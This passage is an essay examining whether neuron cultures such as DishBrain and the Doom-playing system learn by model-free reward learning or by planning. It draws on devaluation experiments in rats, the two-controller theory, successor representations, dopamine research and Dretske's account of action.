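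A further 486 sessions compared the usual feedback with two alternatives. In a "silent" condition, a miss brought four seconds without any stimulation before the ball restarted in a random direction, and a hit brought no special pulse. In a "no-feedback" condition, the ball bounced off the wall behind the paddle after a miss, and play went on. Only the cultures with the usual feedback improved significantly over the session (t = 7.48). In the last 15 minutes they had the longest rallies relative to their own resting activity, followed by the silent group and then the no-feedback group. The cultures therefore needed their misses to have some consequence, in addition to receiving information about the ball.

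### Can anyone reward a culture?

Some readers thought DishBrain unremarkable because programmers had taught artificial neural networks to play Pong by deep reinforcement learning years earlier. Friston and colleagues replied that reinforcement learning cannot explain what the cultures did, because "no one knows what any given in vitro neuronal network finds rewarding". They added that a believer in the free energy principle knows exactly what such a network finds aversive, namely surprise.

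The first half of this argument infers what is true from what people know, but a culture could have something that works as a reward even if nobody had identified it. By the standard behaviourist definition, a consequence is reinforcement if it makes the behaviour before it more frequent, and punishment if it makes that behaviour less frequent. To find out whether grain reinforces a pigeon's pecking, behaviourists give the pigeon grain after it pecks and see whether it pecks more often. On this definition the DishBrain results are a clear case of reinforcement, punishment or both, since hits and misses had different consequences and the activity that produced hits became more common. *Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026), a later study from Cortical Labs and the Honda Research Institute, similarly calls feedback that encourages favourable outcomes "reinforcing".

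The second half of the argument undermines the first, because rewards in reinforcement learning can be negative. If a culture avoids unpredictable input, we can write that avoidance as a reward of −1 for each burst of noise and 0 otherwise. A Q-learner with that reward would lower its value estimates for paddle movements that had led to noise, and would learn to hit the ball without needing to predict the noise. The simulated Pong agents that Friston and colleagues built avoided noise by planning, but the cultures' longer rallies are equally consistent with this simpler method.

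If "finds rewarding" means more than this, such as liking something, then the statement is true of the cultures. But we cannot say what a DQN likes either, and no one concludes that DQNs cannot learn from reward. In Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom*, Kagan himself compares asking whether the cells enjoy a game to asking whether a computer likes its reward function.

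Friston and colleagues have a point about prediction. By the behaviourist's definition, a reinforcer can be identified only after it has worked, so saying that the cultures learned because the feedback reinforced them adds little to saying that they learned. The team used the free energy principle to choose unpredictable noise before the experiment, and it worked. This is an advantage of the principle, and it bears on the paradox of reward. If brain tissue generally avoids unpredictable input, that would help to explain how animals come to value some sensations over others. But it would tell us only what serves as reward in neurons, not whether they learn from it with a model or without one.

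### Unpredictable, or just unpleasantly strong?

The cultures may have been avoiding something other than unpredictability. The noise after a miss differed from the pulse after a hit in voltage, length, rate and arrangement across electrodes, as well as in randomness. Kagan and colleagues chose 150 millivolts for the noise because they expected that voltage to make cells fire whatever state they were in, and so to be more disruptive. A culture that changed its behaviour in response to long, strong stimulation would have produced the same result even if the pattern had been regular.

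The silent condition doesn't settle the matter. Kagan and colleagues read the order of the three groups as a sign that cultures learn more when consequences are more unpredictable. After a silent miss the ball still restarted in a random direction, so a miss brought some uncertainty, though less than a burst of noise. A behaviourist would expect the same order, because the silent condition removes the noise after a miss and the pulse after a hit, leaving only an interruption, which might be a mild punishment. Both accounts also predict that the no-feedback cultures will fail to learn, because they have no consequence to learn from.

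One measurement fits the unpredictability account poorly. The team used the entropy of the cultures' firing, a measure of how disordered it was, as a stand-in for surprise. Entropy rose after noise, as they had predicted. But once they adjusted for the number of spikes, it rose higher after silence than after noise, even though the cultures given silence learned less. Kagan and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch, but reply that disorder inside the cells need not mirror disorder in the input. They add that active inference concerns the surprise an agent *expects* to follow from an action, so minimising entropy may be too simple a description. They call their results supportive but "not conclusive", and note that the statistical properties of the stimulation differed between the control experiments.

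A cleaner experiment would reverse the pairing. After a hit, the culture would receive a random pattern, and after a miss, a fixed pattern with the same voltage, number of pulses and duration. The ball would always restart in the same direction. If cultures avoid unpredictability, they should learn to *miss*. If they respond only to the strength or length of the stimulation, they should learn nothing, because both would be the same after hits and misses. A second comparison would play back to one culture the feedback that another had produced, so that both received the same stimulation but only one could control it. Kagan and colleagues suggest something similar, proposing future tests with stimulation decoupled from the game.

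Even a culture that learned to miss the ball would not rule out model-free learning. It would show that unpredictability acts as a punishment, which a model-free learner could also learn to avoid. None of the DishBrain conditions tests whether the cells choose by anticipating consequences. That would require changing what an action leads to, or how aversive the result is, and checking whether the behaviour changes before the cells have had a chance to relearn it.

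The nearest thing to evidence of anticipation is a remark attached to one of the team's videos. According to the remark, after a hit the paddle often moves towards the place where the ball will return, before the ball has reached the far wall. The culture might be forecasting the ball's path, but that path is regular, so the culture could also have learned to make a certain movement when the ball is in a certain position. A Q-learner trained on the same game would move early too.

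Kagan and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that closely resembles reward learning. Predictable stimulation may stabilise the connections between neurons that were active just before a hit, while unpredictable stimulation may destabilise the connections behind a miss, so that successful patterns of firing persist. The cells would not need to represent where the ball will go in order to improve, though the data don't rule out that they do.

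### The quarrel over "sentience"

The title of the DishBrain paper drew more criticism than its statistics. In March 2023, *Neuron*, the journal that had published the paper, printed a thirty-author letter objecting to its language (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish*). Judging by the reply in the same issue, the letter writers thought the team had oversold its work, used terms without support and left out earlier research, and they worried that misunderstandings would fuel ethical debates.

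Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied in *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* that they had meant "sentience" to be deflationary. They wanted it to have a technical meaning, as "surprise" and "belief" do in the literature on the free energy principle, where surprise is a quantity from information theory and a belief is a probability distribution. They pointed out that they had added a definition during peer review. They accepted that their introduction had omitted some earlier work, which they blamed on limited space, and proposed that future papers include glossaries.

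The reply is fair as a statement of intent. If "sentience" is a technical term here, the paper did not claim that the cells felt anything, and the experiment is no evidence on that question. But a technical term needs one stable meaning, and this one had at least two. The DishBrain paper defines sentience as being "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. The cultures meet that definition, but so does a DQN, since it responds to its input and its connections adapt. Elsewhere the paper requires a sentient system to infer how its actions will influence the environment. This is closer to the definition that Friston and colleagues adopted in 2023, in which sentient behaviour means planning based on predicted sensory consequences. Model-free learners such as a DQN are designed without this kind of planning, so they do not meet the stronger definition. The rally lengths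 do not show that the cultures met it either, and the experiment didn't collect the evidence needed to show that.

### Neurons against algorithms

Another argument for a distinct kind of learning is based on speed. In *Biological Neurons Compete with Deep Reinforcement Learning in Sample Efficiency*, Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues (2024) compared 174 sessions with human cells and 110 with mouse cells against three model-free algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO. A2C and PPO are policy-gradient methods that also learn an estimate of value to guide their training. Each algorithm played 70 rallies, roughly the number a culture plays in 20 minutes.

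To check whether too much input was slowing the algorithms down, the team gave them three kinds of input: an image of 40 × 40 pixels, the positions of the ball and paddle, and the position of the ball alone. In all three comparisons, the cultures averaged the most hits per rally, and only the cultures improved significantly between the first 5 minutes and the last 15 (p ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁶ for mouse cells and p ≈ 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ for human cells).

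| Input to the algorithm | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.231 | 0.318 | 0.400 |
| Ball and paddle positions | 0.913 | 0.958 | 0.610 |
| Ball position | 0.995 | 0.812 | 0.547 |

The algorithms did better on some other measures. A2C significantly increased its share of rallies with three or more hits when it had the image or the ball's position (p = 0.002 for both). With the ball's position alone, its share of these long rallies in the last 15 minutes was larger than the human cells'. The human cells showed the greatest relative improvement, but that measure favours a group that starts badly. *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures* (Khajehnejad, Habibollahi and colleagues, 2025), a journal article, reports the comparison and an analysis of how the cultures' connectivity changed during play.

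Zhou and colleagues found a similar advantage in another task. Their cultures steered through a 6 × 6 grid towards food, guided by a signal that indicated whether the smell was stronger to the left, to the right or straight ahead. Over more than 4,000 hours, the team screened about 1,300 ways of encoding the signal and ended with 12 that consistently produced learning. With these, the cultures scored significantly higher than a tuned DQN that had the same number of steps, but that number was tiny, at most 150 per test. Choosing the best 12 from so many candidates also tends to favour lucky ones, although the team ran each of the 64 shortlisted encodings four times.

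These results suggest that cultures can learn from fewer trials than common deep learning methods, at least over a short session. They don't show that the cultures learn in a different way, because the number of trials a learner needs depends on other things besides whether it has a model, such as its learning rate. In the earlier example of the walk to B, the Q-learner had a learning rate of 0.5 and needed four walks before it valued walking above waiting. With a learning rate of 1, the first walk would set Q(B,go) to 1 and the second would set Q(A,walk) to 0.9, so two walks would be enough. The learning rule would be the same, and the learner would still have no model of what lies at B.

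Deep networks learn slowly because they begin with random connections and change them in small steps, so that one odd result doesn't spoil what they have learned elsewhere. After 70 rallies they had barely begun to learn. Khajehnejad and colleagues argue that brains are unlikely to use the kind of training these networks need. They may well be right, but this counts against only one way of implementing reward learning. They themselves note that reinforcement learning as a mechanism produces fast, flexible learning in animals.

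### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026, Cortical Labs released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing *Doom*, a three-dimensional shooting game from 1993. According to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play 'Doom'*, the system did better than one that fired at random, though it still lost often. Unlike DishBrain, it used a standard reward-learning algorithm, PPO, around the cells.

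In *doom-neuron*, the code that the independent developer Sean Cole published for the project, two pieces of software connect the cells to the game. The encoder, a neural network, receives the game's screen and the distances to nearby walls, and chooses how to stimulate the cells. The decoder turns counts of the resulting spikes into movements and shots. PPO adjusts both to earn more reward in the game. It cannot calculate how a change in stimulation will alter the firing of living cells, so it uses the policy-gradient method for the encoder, making a pattern of stimulation more likely if a good score followed it.

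The software may have learned to play while the cells merely passed its decisions along. Buntz (2026), in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, drew attention to Cole's comment that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it starts to choose the actions by itself. Cole was describing an optional, more complex decoder, and suspected that random spikes in the simulator might be responsible. For the video, he used a simple decoder that scores each action by a weighted sum of the spike counts, with nothing added.

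Cole also included two ablations, tests that remove a component to see what depends on it. One sets every spike count to zero. The other replaces the counts with random numbers between 0 and 1, according to the project documentation on Mintlify. Cole reports that both result in "zero learning" and concludes that the cells do the learning.

That doesn't follow, because both tests cut the only path from the encoder to the game. With the simple decoder, the result of the first ablation was guaranteed, since spike counts of zero give every action a score of zero, whatever the weights. Suppose the encoder has learned to make the player turn right when an enemy appears on the right. It stimulates an electrode, the cells nearby fire, and the decoder turns the player to the right. Even if the cells responded in exactly the same way every time, like a wire, replacing their signal with zeros or noise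 would still ruin the performance.

Buntz (2026), in *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*, ran Cole's code with no living neurons. In 451 episodes on one machine, the player passed a modest score in 27% of episodes with the signal intact, 7% when it was replaced with random numbers and 8% when it was replaced with zeros. The player never killed an enemy, and results varied widely between runs. Buntz takes the gap as evidence that the decoder is not playing the game alone, and acknowledges that a test without cells cannot show whether cells learn. But because a gap between the intact and ablated systems can appear with no cells present, finding such a gap with a living culture is not evidence that the culture learned.

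Cole has better evidence. He says the reward kept improving after he froze the encoder, and he argues that the cells change with experience, so the same stimulation produces different spikes later in training. But he gives no figures, and his default settings let the decoder keep learning. A convincing test would freeze both the encoder and the decoder, then compare a living culture with a substitute whose responses never change. According to Scientific American, the combined system also outperformed the algorithm alone, but cells could help an algorithm by transforming its input usefully without learning anything.

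If later tests find that the cells learn *Doom*, that result will be hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody can reward a culture. By default, Cole's code gives the cells positive or negative feedback depending on the reward earned in the game. It can also strengthen the feedback when the result is unexpected, using a prediction error like the one in Q-learning.

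## Do model-free learners pass the tests for goal-directed action?

Psychologists who train rats have long faced the same ambiguity that arises with the cultured neurons. A rat that presses a lever for food may be pressing in order to get the food, or past rewards may have tied pressing to the sight of the lever, so that the rat would press whether or not it still wanted the food. An experimenter can separate these possibilities by changing what pressing leads to, or what the food is worth to the rat.

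### A belief and a desire

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed that an animal's action is intentional if it depends on a belief about what the action causes and a desire for that outcome. *GOALIATH*, a later theory of goal-directed behaviour, calls these the belief criterion and the desire criterion. Someone who goes to the fridge for milk meets both, because they wouldn't go if they learned that the fridge was empty or stopped wanting milk. A rat could meet both by predicting one step ahead, without working backwards from an end state. Friston and colleagues require that backward reasoning for intentional behaviour, so the two criteria are closer to what they call sentient behaviour.

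Behaviour that looks purposeful can fail the belief criterion. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, a food bowl moved away from chicks when they walked towards it and came closer when they walked away. The chicks kept chasing the bowl and got the food only about 30% of the time. Allen and Bekoff objected that a 30% success rate might be enough to sustain a chick's belief that approaching brings food. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied with the example of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. They then arranged that any peck cancelled the food. The pecking died out, which brought the food back. The signal then predicted food again, and the pigeon resumed pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking brought food, getting food on trials when it didn't peck should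 not have restored the pecking.

A Q-learner would do better than the pigeon. Its value for pecking would fall towards zero, while its value for holding back would stay high once it had tried that, so it would learn to hold back. The pigeon seems to fail because the signal itself triggers pecking as long as it predicts food, regardless of what the pecking does. Psychologists call this a Pavlovian response. A Q-learner stores values for actions, so it can learn how much reward follows each action without any belief about what its actions cause.

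A model-free learner can also pass contingency degradation, the standard test of the belief criterion. The experimenter starts giving free food, so that food is as likely when the rat doesn't press as when it does. A rat that is sensitive to the effects of pressing should press less, and rats do. Suppose each second with a press brings food with probability 0.05, and the experimenter raises the probability for seconds without a press from 0 to 0.05. If we ignore later rewards, a Q-learner's entry for pressing stays at 0.05 while its entry for resting climbs from 0 to 0.05, and the slightest effort involved in pressing then tips the choice towards rest. The Q-learner passes, given time, because food keeps arriving during the test and each delivery corrects the table. It will fail only if the test gives it nothing to learn from.

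### Poisoned pellets

Outcome devaluation is one test for goal-directed action. In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food, either sugar or grain pellets, and gave them the other kind regardless of what they did. After training, the experimenters took the lever away and made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, until the rats refused it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food. The experimenters then returned the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes the procedure in more detail.

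In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats pressed the lever less if they had developed an aversion to the food they earned by pressing than if they had developed one to the free food. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill. Later tests also found the two aversions about equally strong, so a milder aversion in the free-food group can't explain it either. The rats could not have learned during the test that pressing now led to a food they disliked, so they must already have had some knowledge of which food the lever produced.

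This knowledge doesn't always control what a rat does. Adams (1982) gave some rats 100 rewarded presses and others 500 before making the food aversive. The 100-press group then pressed less, while the 500-press group pressed as much as rats whose food was still good. Psychologists call the second group's behaviour a habit.

Passing the test doesn't require much sophistication. Klossek, Russell and Dickinson (2008) let children aged two to four touch pictures on a screen to start clips from two cartoons, then showed them one of the cartoons repeatedly. When the children could choose again, they favoured the picture that had started the other cartoon, even though touching the pictures no longer played either cartoon.

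### The walk to B, after the food goes bad

The learner from the earlier example can take the same test. It has walked from A to B so often that its values have settled, with Q(A,walk) at 0.9, Q(B,go) at 1 and Q(A,wait) at 0.5. While it is away from A and B, the food becomes worthless. As before, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9.

| Walk since the change | Target for Q(A,walk) | New Q(A,walk) | Target for Q(B,go) | New Q(B,go) |
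|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.675 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.225 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.125 |

When the learner first walks to B, B still has its old value of 1, so the learner's estimate for walking doesn't change. It discovers the bad food only after that update. Q(A,walk) starts to drop on the second walk and falls below the sure 0.5 for waiting only after the third. A model-based learner that has found out elsewhere that the food is worthless calculates that walking is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so it waits from the first trial.

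A higher learning rate would reduce the three wasted walks to two, but it would not reproduce what Adams and Dickinson found. They compared two groups of rats, neither of which received any food during the test. Two Q-learners tested this way, one with spoiled food and one with good food, would both receive a reward of 0 on every walk, so their tables would change in the same way and their behaviour would not differ at any learning rate. The moderately trained rats did differ, so a plain Q-table can't explain their behaviour. A learner that stores only a policy can't explain it either, because spoiling the food elsewhere would not change its tendency to walk.

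### Two controllers

The heavily trained rats behaved as a Q-learner would, and the moderately trained rats behaved like a planner. To explain both results, Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based Competition between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control* (2005) that the brain runs a model-based controller and a model-free one side by side. Each estimates how good the available actions are and how uncertain those estimates are, and the controller with the less uncertain estimates selects the action.

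Early in training the planner has the advantage, as it did after the first walk to B. But searching through a model takes computation and introduces errors, which build up with every step. After many trials the stored values are accurate and need no search, so control passes to them. The theory also predicts that the last action before the food will take longer to become a habit than an earlier one, because the planner has fewer steps to search. Consistent with the theory, rats with lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, still respond to devaluation after long training, while rats with lesions in part of the prefrontal cortex ignore it even after short training.

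*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* keeps the two controllers but weighs the accuracy of planning against the time it takes. Its simulated rat earns a reward of 1 by pressing a lever and then entering the food tray. Poisoning the food then changes the reward to −1. This model is also meant to reproduce the loss of sensitivity to such a change with overtraining.

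Real rats don't consistently follow the overtraining rule. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, animals trained to press for alcohol for at least 100 sessions still pressed less after free access to it. By contrast, *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* reports that rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session but rapidly lost that sensitivity when the lever's arrival marked the start of each trial. Choice also matters. In Kosaki and Dickinson (2010), rats trained extensively on two levers with different foods remained sensitive, while rats with one lever and the same two foods did not.

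The reward schedule is another problem for the theory. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available only after some time has passed. Perez and Dickinson report that early attempts to find a devaluation effect all used interval schedules and all failed. Dickinson and colleagues (1983) then matched the two schedules so that a press was equally likely to be rewarded on either. Devaluation still affected only the rats on the ratio schedule. In standard reinforcement learning, with or without a model, an action's value depends on its probability of bringing reward, and this probability was the same for both groups.

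Perez and Dickinson argue that goal-directed control depends on whether an animal can notice that pressing faster brings more food. At one pellet per ten presses, going from 20 to 40 presses a minute doubles the food from 2 pellets a minute to 4. If a new pellet becomes available about once a minute, the same change might raise it only from 0.95 to 0.98 (these figures come from their formula for interval schedules, with both constants set to 1). They think such a weak correlation leaves the habit system in control. Their account also covers overtraining, because a rat that presses at a steady rate no longer experiences what a change of rate would do. If they are right, "goal-directed" and "model-based" overlap but aren't the same. Even then, a Q-learner can't fully explain the rats' behaviour, because in some conditions they still do things it can't.

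### Learning without reward

Maze experiments had suggested the same conclusion much earlier. In 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran hungry rats once a day through a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found it only from the eleventh day. Until then the third group made many errors. A day after first finding food, they made about as few errors as the rats that had always found it. Tolman called this latent learning and concluded that the rats had been forming a map of the maze.

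A Q-learner would learn nothing from ten days without reward, since all its Q-values would still be zero. Once food was introduced, its value would spread back one choice point per run, taking 14 rewarded runs to reach the first. A method that credits every choice in a run at once would learn faster. But if one rewarded run were enough for it to learn the maze, the rats rewarded from the first day should have learned just as fast, and their errors fell only gradually.

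A better behaviourist reply was that leaving the maze is itself a small reward. On this view, the rats had built up weak preferences for the correct turns, and the food only made them keener to act on those preferences. This is hard to rule out with a single maze and a single kind of food. The devaluation experiments give clearer evidence, because an overall change in eagerness can't explain why rats work less for a devalued food but not for the other one.

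In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) turned a bad outcome into a good one. Each time a metal lever slid briefly into the cage, their rats received a solution as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats found it disgusting and learned to keep away from the lever. The researchers then depleted the rats of sodium for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats rushed over, jumped on it and gnawed it, before they had tasted the salt again.

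By then, any learner that stores a single value for the lever would have a negative one, and nothing had happened to correct it. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* therefore proposes that the body's current state alters a cue's value when the cue appears. A model of the world would not be enough by itself either, because a planner could predict that the lever means salt but would remember salt as disgusting. The rat also needs some mechanism, presumably innate, that connects a shortage of sodium with the taste of salt.

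The salt in this experiment arrived whatever the rats did, so approaching the lever was a Pavlovian response, like the pigeon's pecking. The result strongly suggests that rats store what a cue predicts as well as how good it was, but it doesn't test whether they believe their actions have effects.

### Do rats have to taste the food again?

Some actions respond to a change in an outcome's value only after the animal has learned the new value by tasting the outcome again, which is called incentive learning. Heyes and Dickinson mention rats that learned to work for food or sugar water while hungry. When the rats were thirsty instead, they changed their behaviour appropriately only if they had already been able to consume both while thirsty.

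In *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) found the devaluation effect within a single sequence of actions. Sixteen thirsty rats learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for a drink. After one session with sugar water as the drink, half of them received an injection that made them ill at once. The other half received it six hours later, too late to link the illness with the sugar. In a test the next day without sugar water, the rats that had fallen ill at once performed the second action less than the others, but the two groups did not differ on the first action. In a further experiment, the rats also performed the first action less if they had tasted the sugar water again before the test.

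So a rat can know what its action leads to and still act on an outdated estimate of the result's worth. A planner would do the same if it looked up the worth of each outcome in a table that only tasting could correct. Balleine and Dickinson have also linked this learning through tasting to conscious feeling. However, Robert Rescorla found that rats changed their choices without tasting the reward again, and Balleine and colleagues suggest that the distance between action and reward explains the conflicting results.

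*incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that incentive learning seems to contradict the salt result, since the salt-starved rats didn't need to taste the salt again. Findings by Balleine and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. These researchers think that a Pavlovian process, which adjusts at once, influences responses close to the reward, while actions further from it depend on values learned by experience. Approaching a cue for salt is a response close to the reward, so it could change without another taste.

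### Can a model-free learner include its own hunger?

A defender of model-free learning could say that a rat's state includes the condition of its body, so "lever, short of sodium" and "lever, sodium normal" would be different states with separate entries in the table. That works for needs the animal has experienced, since a rat that has often been hungry and often been full could store values for each condition and switch between them instantly. But the rats in the salt experiment had never been short of sodium, so the new entry would still have its starting value of zero. The rats should then have been indifferent to the lever, but they were eager.

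Another option is to put the need into the reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive that measures how far the body is from its ideal condition. In a simple version, the reward is the amount by which an event reduces the drive. If the ideal sodium level is 10 and a mouthful of salt adds 2, the reward is −2 for a rat at 10, which moves away from the ideal, and +2 for a rat at 6, which moves closer. This agrees with *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium*, in which a taste of salt lowered the activity of rats' dopamine neurons under normal conditions and raised it sharply after sodium depletion. The drive explains why the taste changes from punishment to reward, but the value stored for the lever would still be negative until the rat had tasted the salt in its new condition.

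*Reward Bases* solves that problem with very little machinery. Its learner keeps a separate value for each type of reward, trains each with its own prediction error, and adds them up using weights that depend on the body's needs:

V = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

If the lever predicts one unit of salt and the weight for salt changes from −1 to +1, the value of the lever immediately changes from −1 to +1 too. The learner still counts as model-free because it doesn't predict the next state, but it does predict the *type* of reward, which an ordinary Q-value leaves out. It could also pass Adams and Dickinson's test if sugar and grain counted as separate types. However, a brain may not have a separate channel for every food an experimenter might choose, and the learner would also need channels for outcomes such as cartoons.

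### Between a table and a map

Peter Dayan's successor representation (1993) extends the same idea from types of reward to states. For each action, the learner stores an estimate of how often each later state or event will occur, with more distant occurrences discounted. It learns these estimates by correcting prediction errors, much as Q-learning does, and separately records what each state or event is worth. To value an action, it multiplies each estimate by the worth of that state or event and adds up the results.

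In the walk to B, the learner would store 1 for reaching B and 0.9 for the food, which comes a step later. Reaching B has a reward of 0 and the food has a reward of 1, so walking is worth 1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. When the food becomes worthless, the sum drops to 0 and the learner waits from the first trial, as the planner does.

The two learners respond differently to another kind of change. Suppose the food is as good as ever, but someone puts the learner at B, where it finds that "go" now leads to an empty room. It then returns to A. The planner combines "walking leads to B" with "B now leads to nothing" and stays where it is. The other learner still has 0.9 stored for meeting the food after walking from A, so it sets off. It has stored what tends to follow its actions over the long run, but not the individual steps in between.

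Ida Momennejad and colleagues (2017) tested how people adjust to new rewards and new routes, and found that they adjusted better to new rewards. A pure planner should handle both equally well, while a learner with only a successor representation should fail completely on new routes, so people probably combine planning with a successor representation. This makes outcome devaluation weaker evidence for planning than it once seemed. A rat that passes the devaluation test must represent the outcome, but it may not need a map that it can search step by step.

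### The two-step task

Researchers have tried to measure the balance between the two controllers in people, usually with a task that Daw and colleagues published in 2011. A participant first chooses left or right. Left usually leads to a blue screen and right to a green one, but in 30% of trials each leads to the other screen. On the second screen, the participant makes another choice, which may earn money. The chances of winning drift slowly over the trials.

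Rare transitions help distinguish model-free learners from planners. Suppose someone picks left, lands on green through a rare transition and wins. A model-free learner that credits the win to its first choice will pick left again. A planner will pick right, because green is good at the moment and right is more likely to lead there.

| What happened after the first choice | Model-free learner's next first choice | Model-based learner's next first choice |
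|---|---|---|
| Usual screen, win | Repeat | Repeat |
| Usual screen, no win | Switch | Switch |
| Rare screen, win | Repeat | Switch |
| Rare screen, no win | Switch | Repeat |

These patterns are tendencies, because one trial changes the estimates only slightly. People showed a mixture of the two, and for years psychologists treated a person's position between them as a measure of how much that person plans.

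Two criticisms have weakened this reading. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan (2015) showed that a model-free learner can imitate the planner if its state includes what happened on the last trial. It only has to learn that left is the better choice after a win on blue and right after a win on green, and with enough practice these become ordinary table entries. A recurrent network trained without a model has also produced the planner's pattern. Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare (2020) found that people who received fuller instructions behaved almost entirely like planners. They argue that a person who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can look partly model-free. Because planning and habit can each look like the other, a score on this task is weak evidence of mechanism unless the researcher also knows how the person or system understands the task and how much practice they have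 had.

### What does dopamine signal?

The strongest biological evidence for model-free learning is that dopamine activity resembles the prediction error model-free methods learn from. *Modelling Individual Differences in the Form of Pavlovian Conditioned Approach Responses* describes how dopamine neurons first respond to an unexpected reward and, with training, respond instead to the signal that predicts it. The prediction error in a stored value shifts in the same way. But the paper also notes that experiments by Flagel and colleagues raise doubts about whether model-free methods alone can explain this kind of learning.

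Devaluation tests this directly, because a stored value should stay the same until the animal experiences the signal followed by the devalued reward. In *Value-Driven Adaptations of Mesolimbic Dopamine Release*, Robke, Arbab and colleagues (2024) trained male rats to expect food after a signal and then let them eat their fill. Dopamine release in response to the signal fell rapidly, without any new pairings. It fell whether the rats had filled up on the same food or a different one, so the drop may reflect general fullness more than knowledge of which food was coming. Robke and colleagues conclude that both model-based and model-free mechanisms govern the release. In a similar result, the dopamine response to a cue changed after selective feeding. *Reward Bases* reproduces that change without a model of the world, by reweighting its stored values.

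Some researchers question whether dopamine signals a prediction error. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues (2022) reported that dopamine release in mice did not match the standard theory in several tests. They proposed that the release reflects a search for causes, which works backwards from a reward to whatever tends to come before it. Lechen Qian and colleagues (2025) responded with a form of contingency degradation in which mice received extra, unsignalled rewards. They found that a standard prediction error accounted for the dopamine response, provided the model's states also described the time between signals.

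Dopamine may also help animals build models. Melissa Sharpe and colleagues (2017) found that brief bursts of dopamine activity helped rats learn that one neutral cue follows another, the kind of fact a model contains and a Q-table doesn't.

### Giving the tests to machines

The tests are fairly strong evidence that rats and young children can choose actions based on their outcomes and how much they currently value those outcomes. Plain Q-learning therefore does not fully explain their behaviour, although it describes their habits well. Testing a machine raises a different difficulty, because its designer decides what it can detect.

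The design of a deep Q-network guarantees that it will fail a devaluation test once its training has finished. A programmer devalues the food by changing the reward function, but the network doesn't receive rewards as an input when it chooses. Its connections are also fixed, so it will output the same values as before.

The programmer can just as easily make a model-free learner pass by adding the food's condition to the state and training the learner under both conditions. For example, a light could turn red when the food is worthless. The learner will then stop working for the food as soon as the light turns red, but only because it looks up a different row of its table.

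A test can rule this out only if the change is new to the learner. Adams and Dickinson's rats had never pressed a lever for a food that had made them ill, so they could not have stored a response to that combination. An equivalent test for a network would train it with many actions and many foods, spoil some foods during training, and withhold some combinations of action and spoiled food until the end. If the network avoided the right actions when tested on those combinations, it would have had to combine what an action leads to with the current value of that outcome, whatever method had trained it.

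A failure would be harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson warn that an animal may fail because the experimenter has changed the wrong thing, as with the thirsty rats that had not yet tasted the sugar water while thirsty. A network might likewise need some experience of the spoiled food before it could use the information. Heyes and Dickinson also point out that evolution makes unthinking behaviour look rational in an animal's natural surroundings, so an experimenter has to test the animal where its actions no longer have their usual results. Training does the same for a network, so a high score on the tasks it trained on is poor evidence that it acts for the sake of an outcome.

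## Is learning from reward enough to make something an agent that acts for reasons?

Devaluation and similar tests show how an animal responds when its world changes. The philosopher Fred Dretske asked instead how the behaviour arose. On his account, a movement is an action if an internal state came to control it through learning, because of what that state indicates. This doesn't require foresight, so a model-free learner could act in this sense.

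### What an internal state indicates

Dretske (2004), in *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, distinguished triggering causes from structuring causes. Moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming are structuring causes because they explain why moving the mouse has that effect. Events in the body likewise trigger an animal's behaviour, but Dretske argued that facts about what an internal state represents can be structuring causes of that behaviour. Meaning would then help explain what the animal does.

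*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) illustrates Dretske's theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. The bird's visual system enters a certain state whenever red pellets are in view, and the bird learns to peck when it is in that state, partly because the state accompanies red pellets. If the state had accompanied gravel, pecking would have brought no food and the habit would not have formed. Dretske concludes that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird pecks because it thinks there are pellets in front of it.

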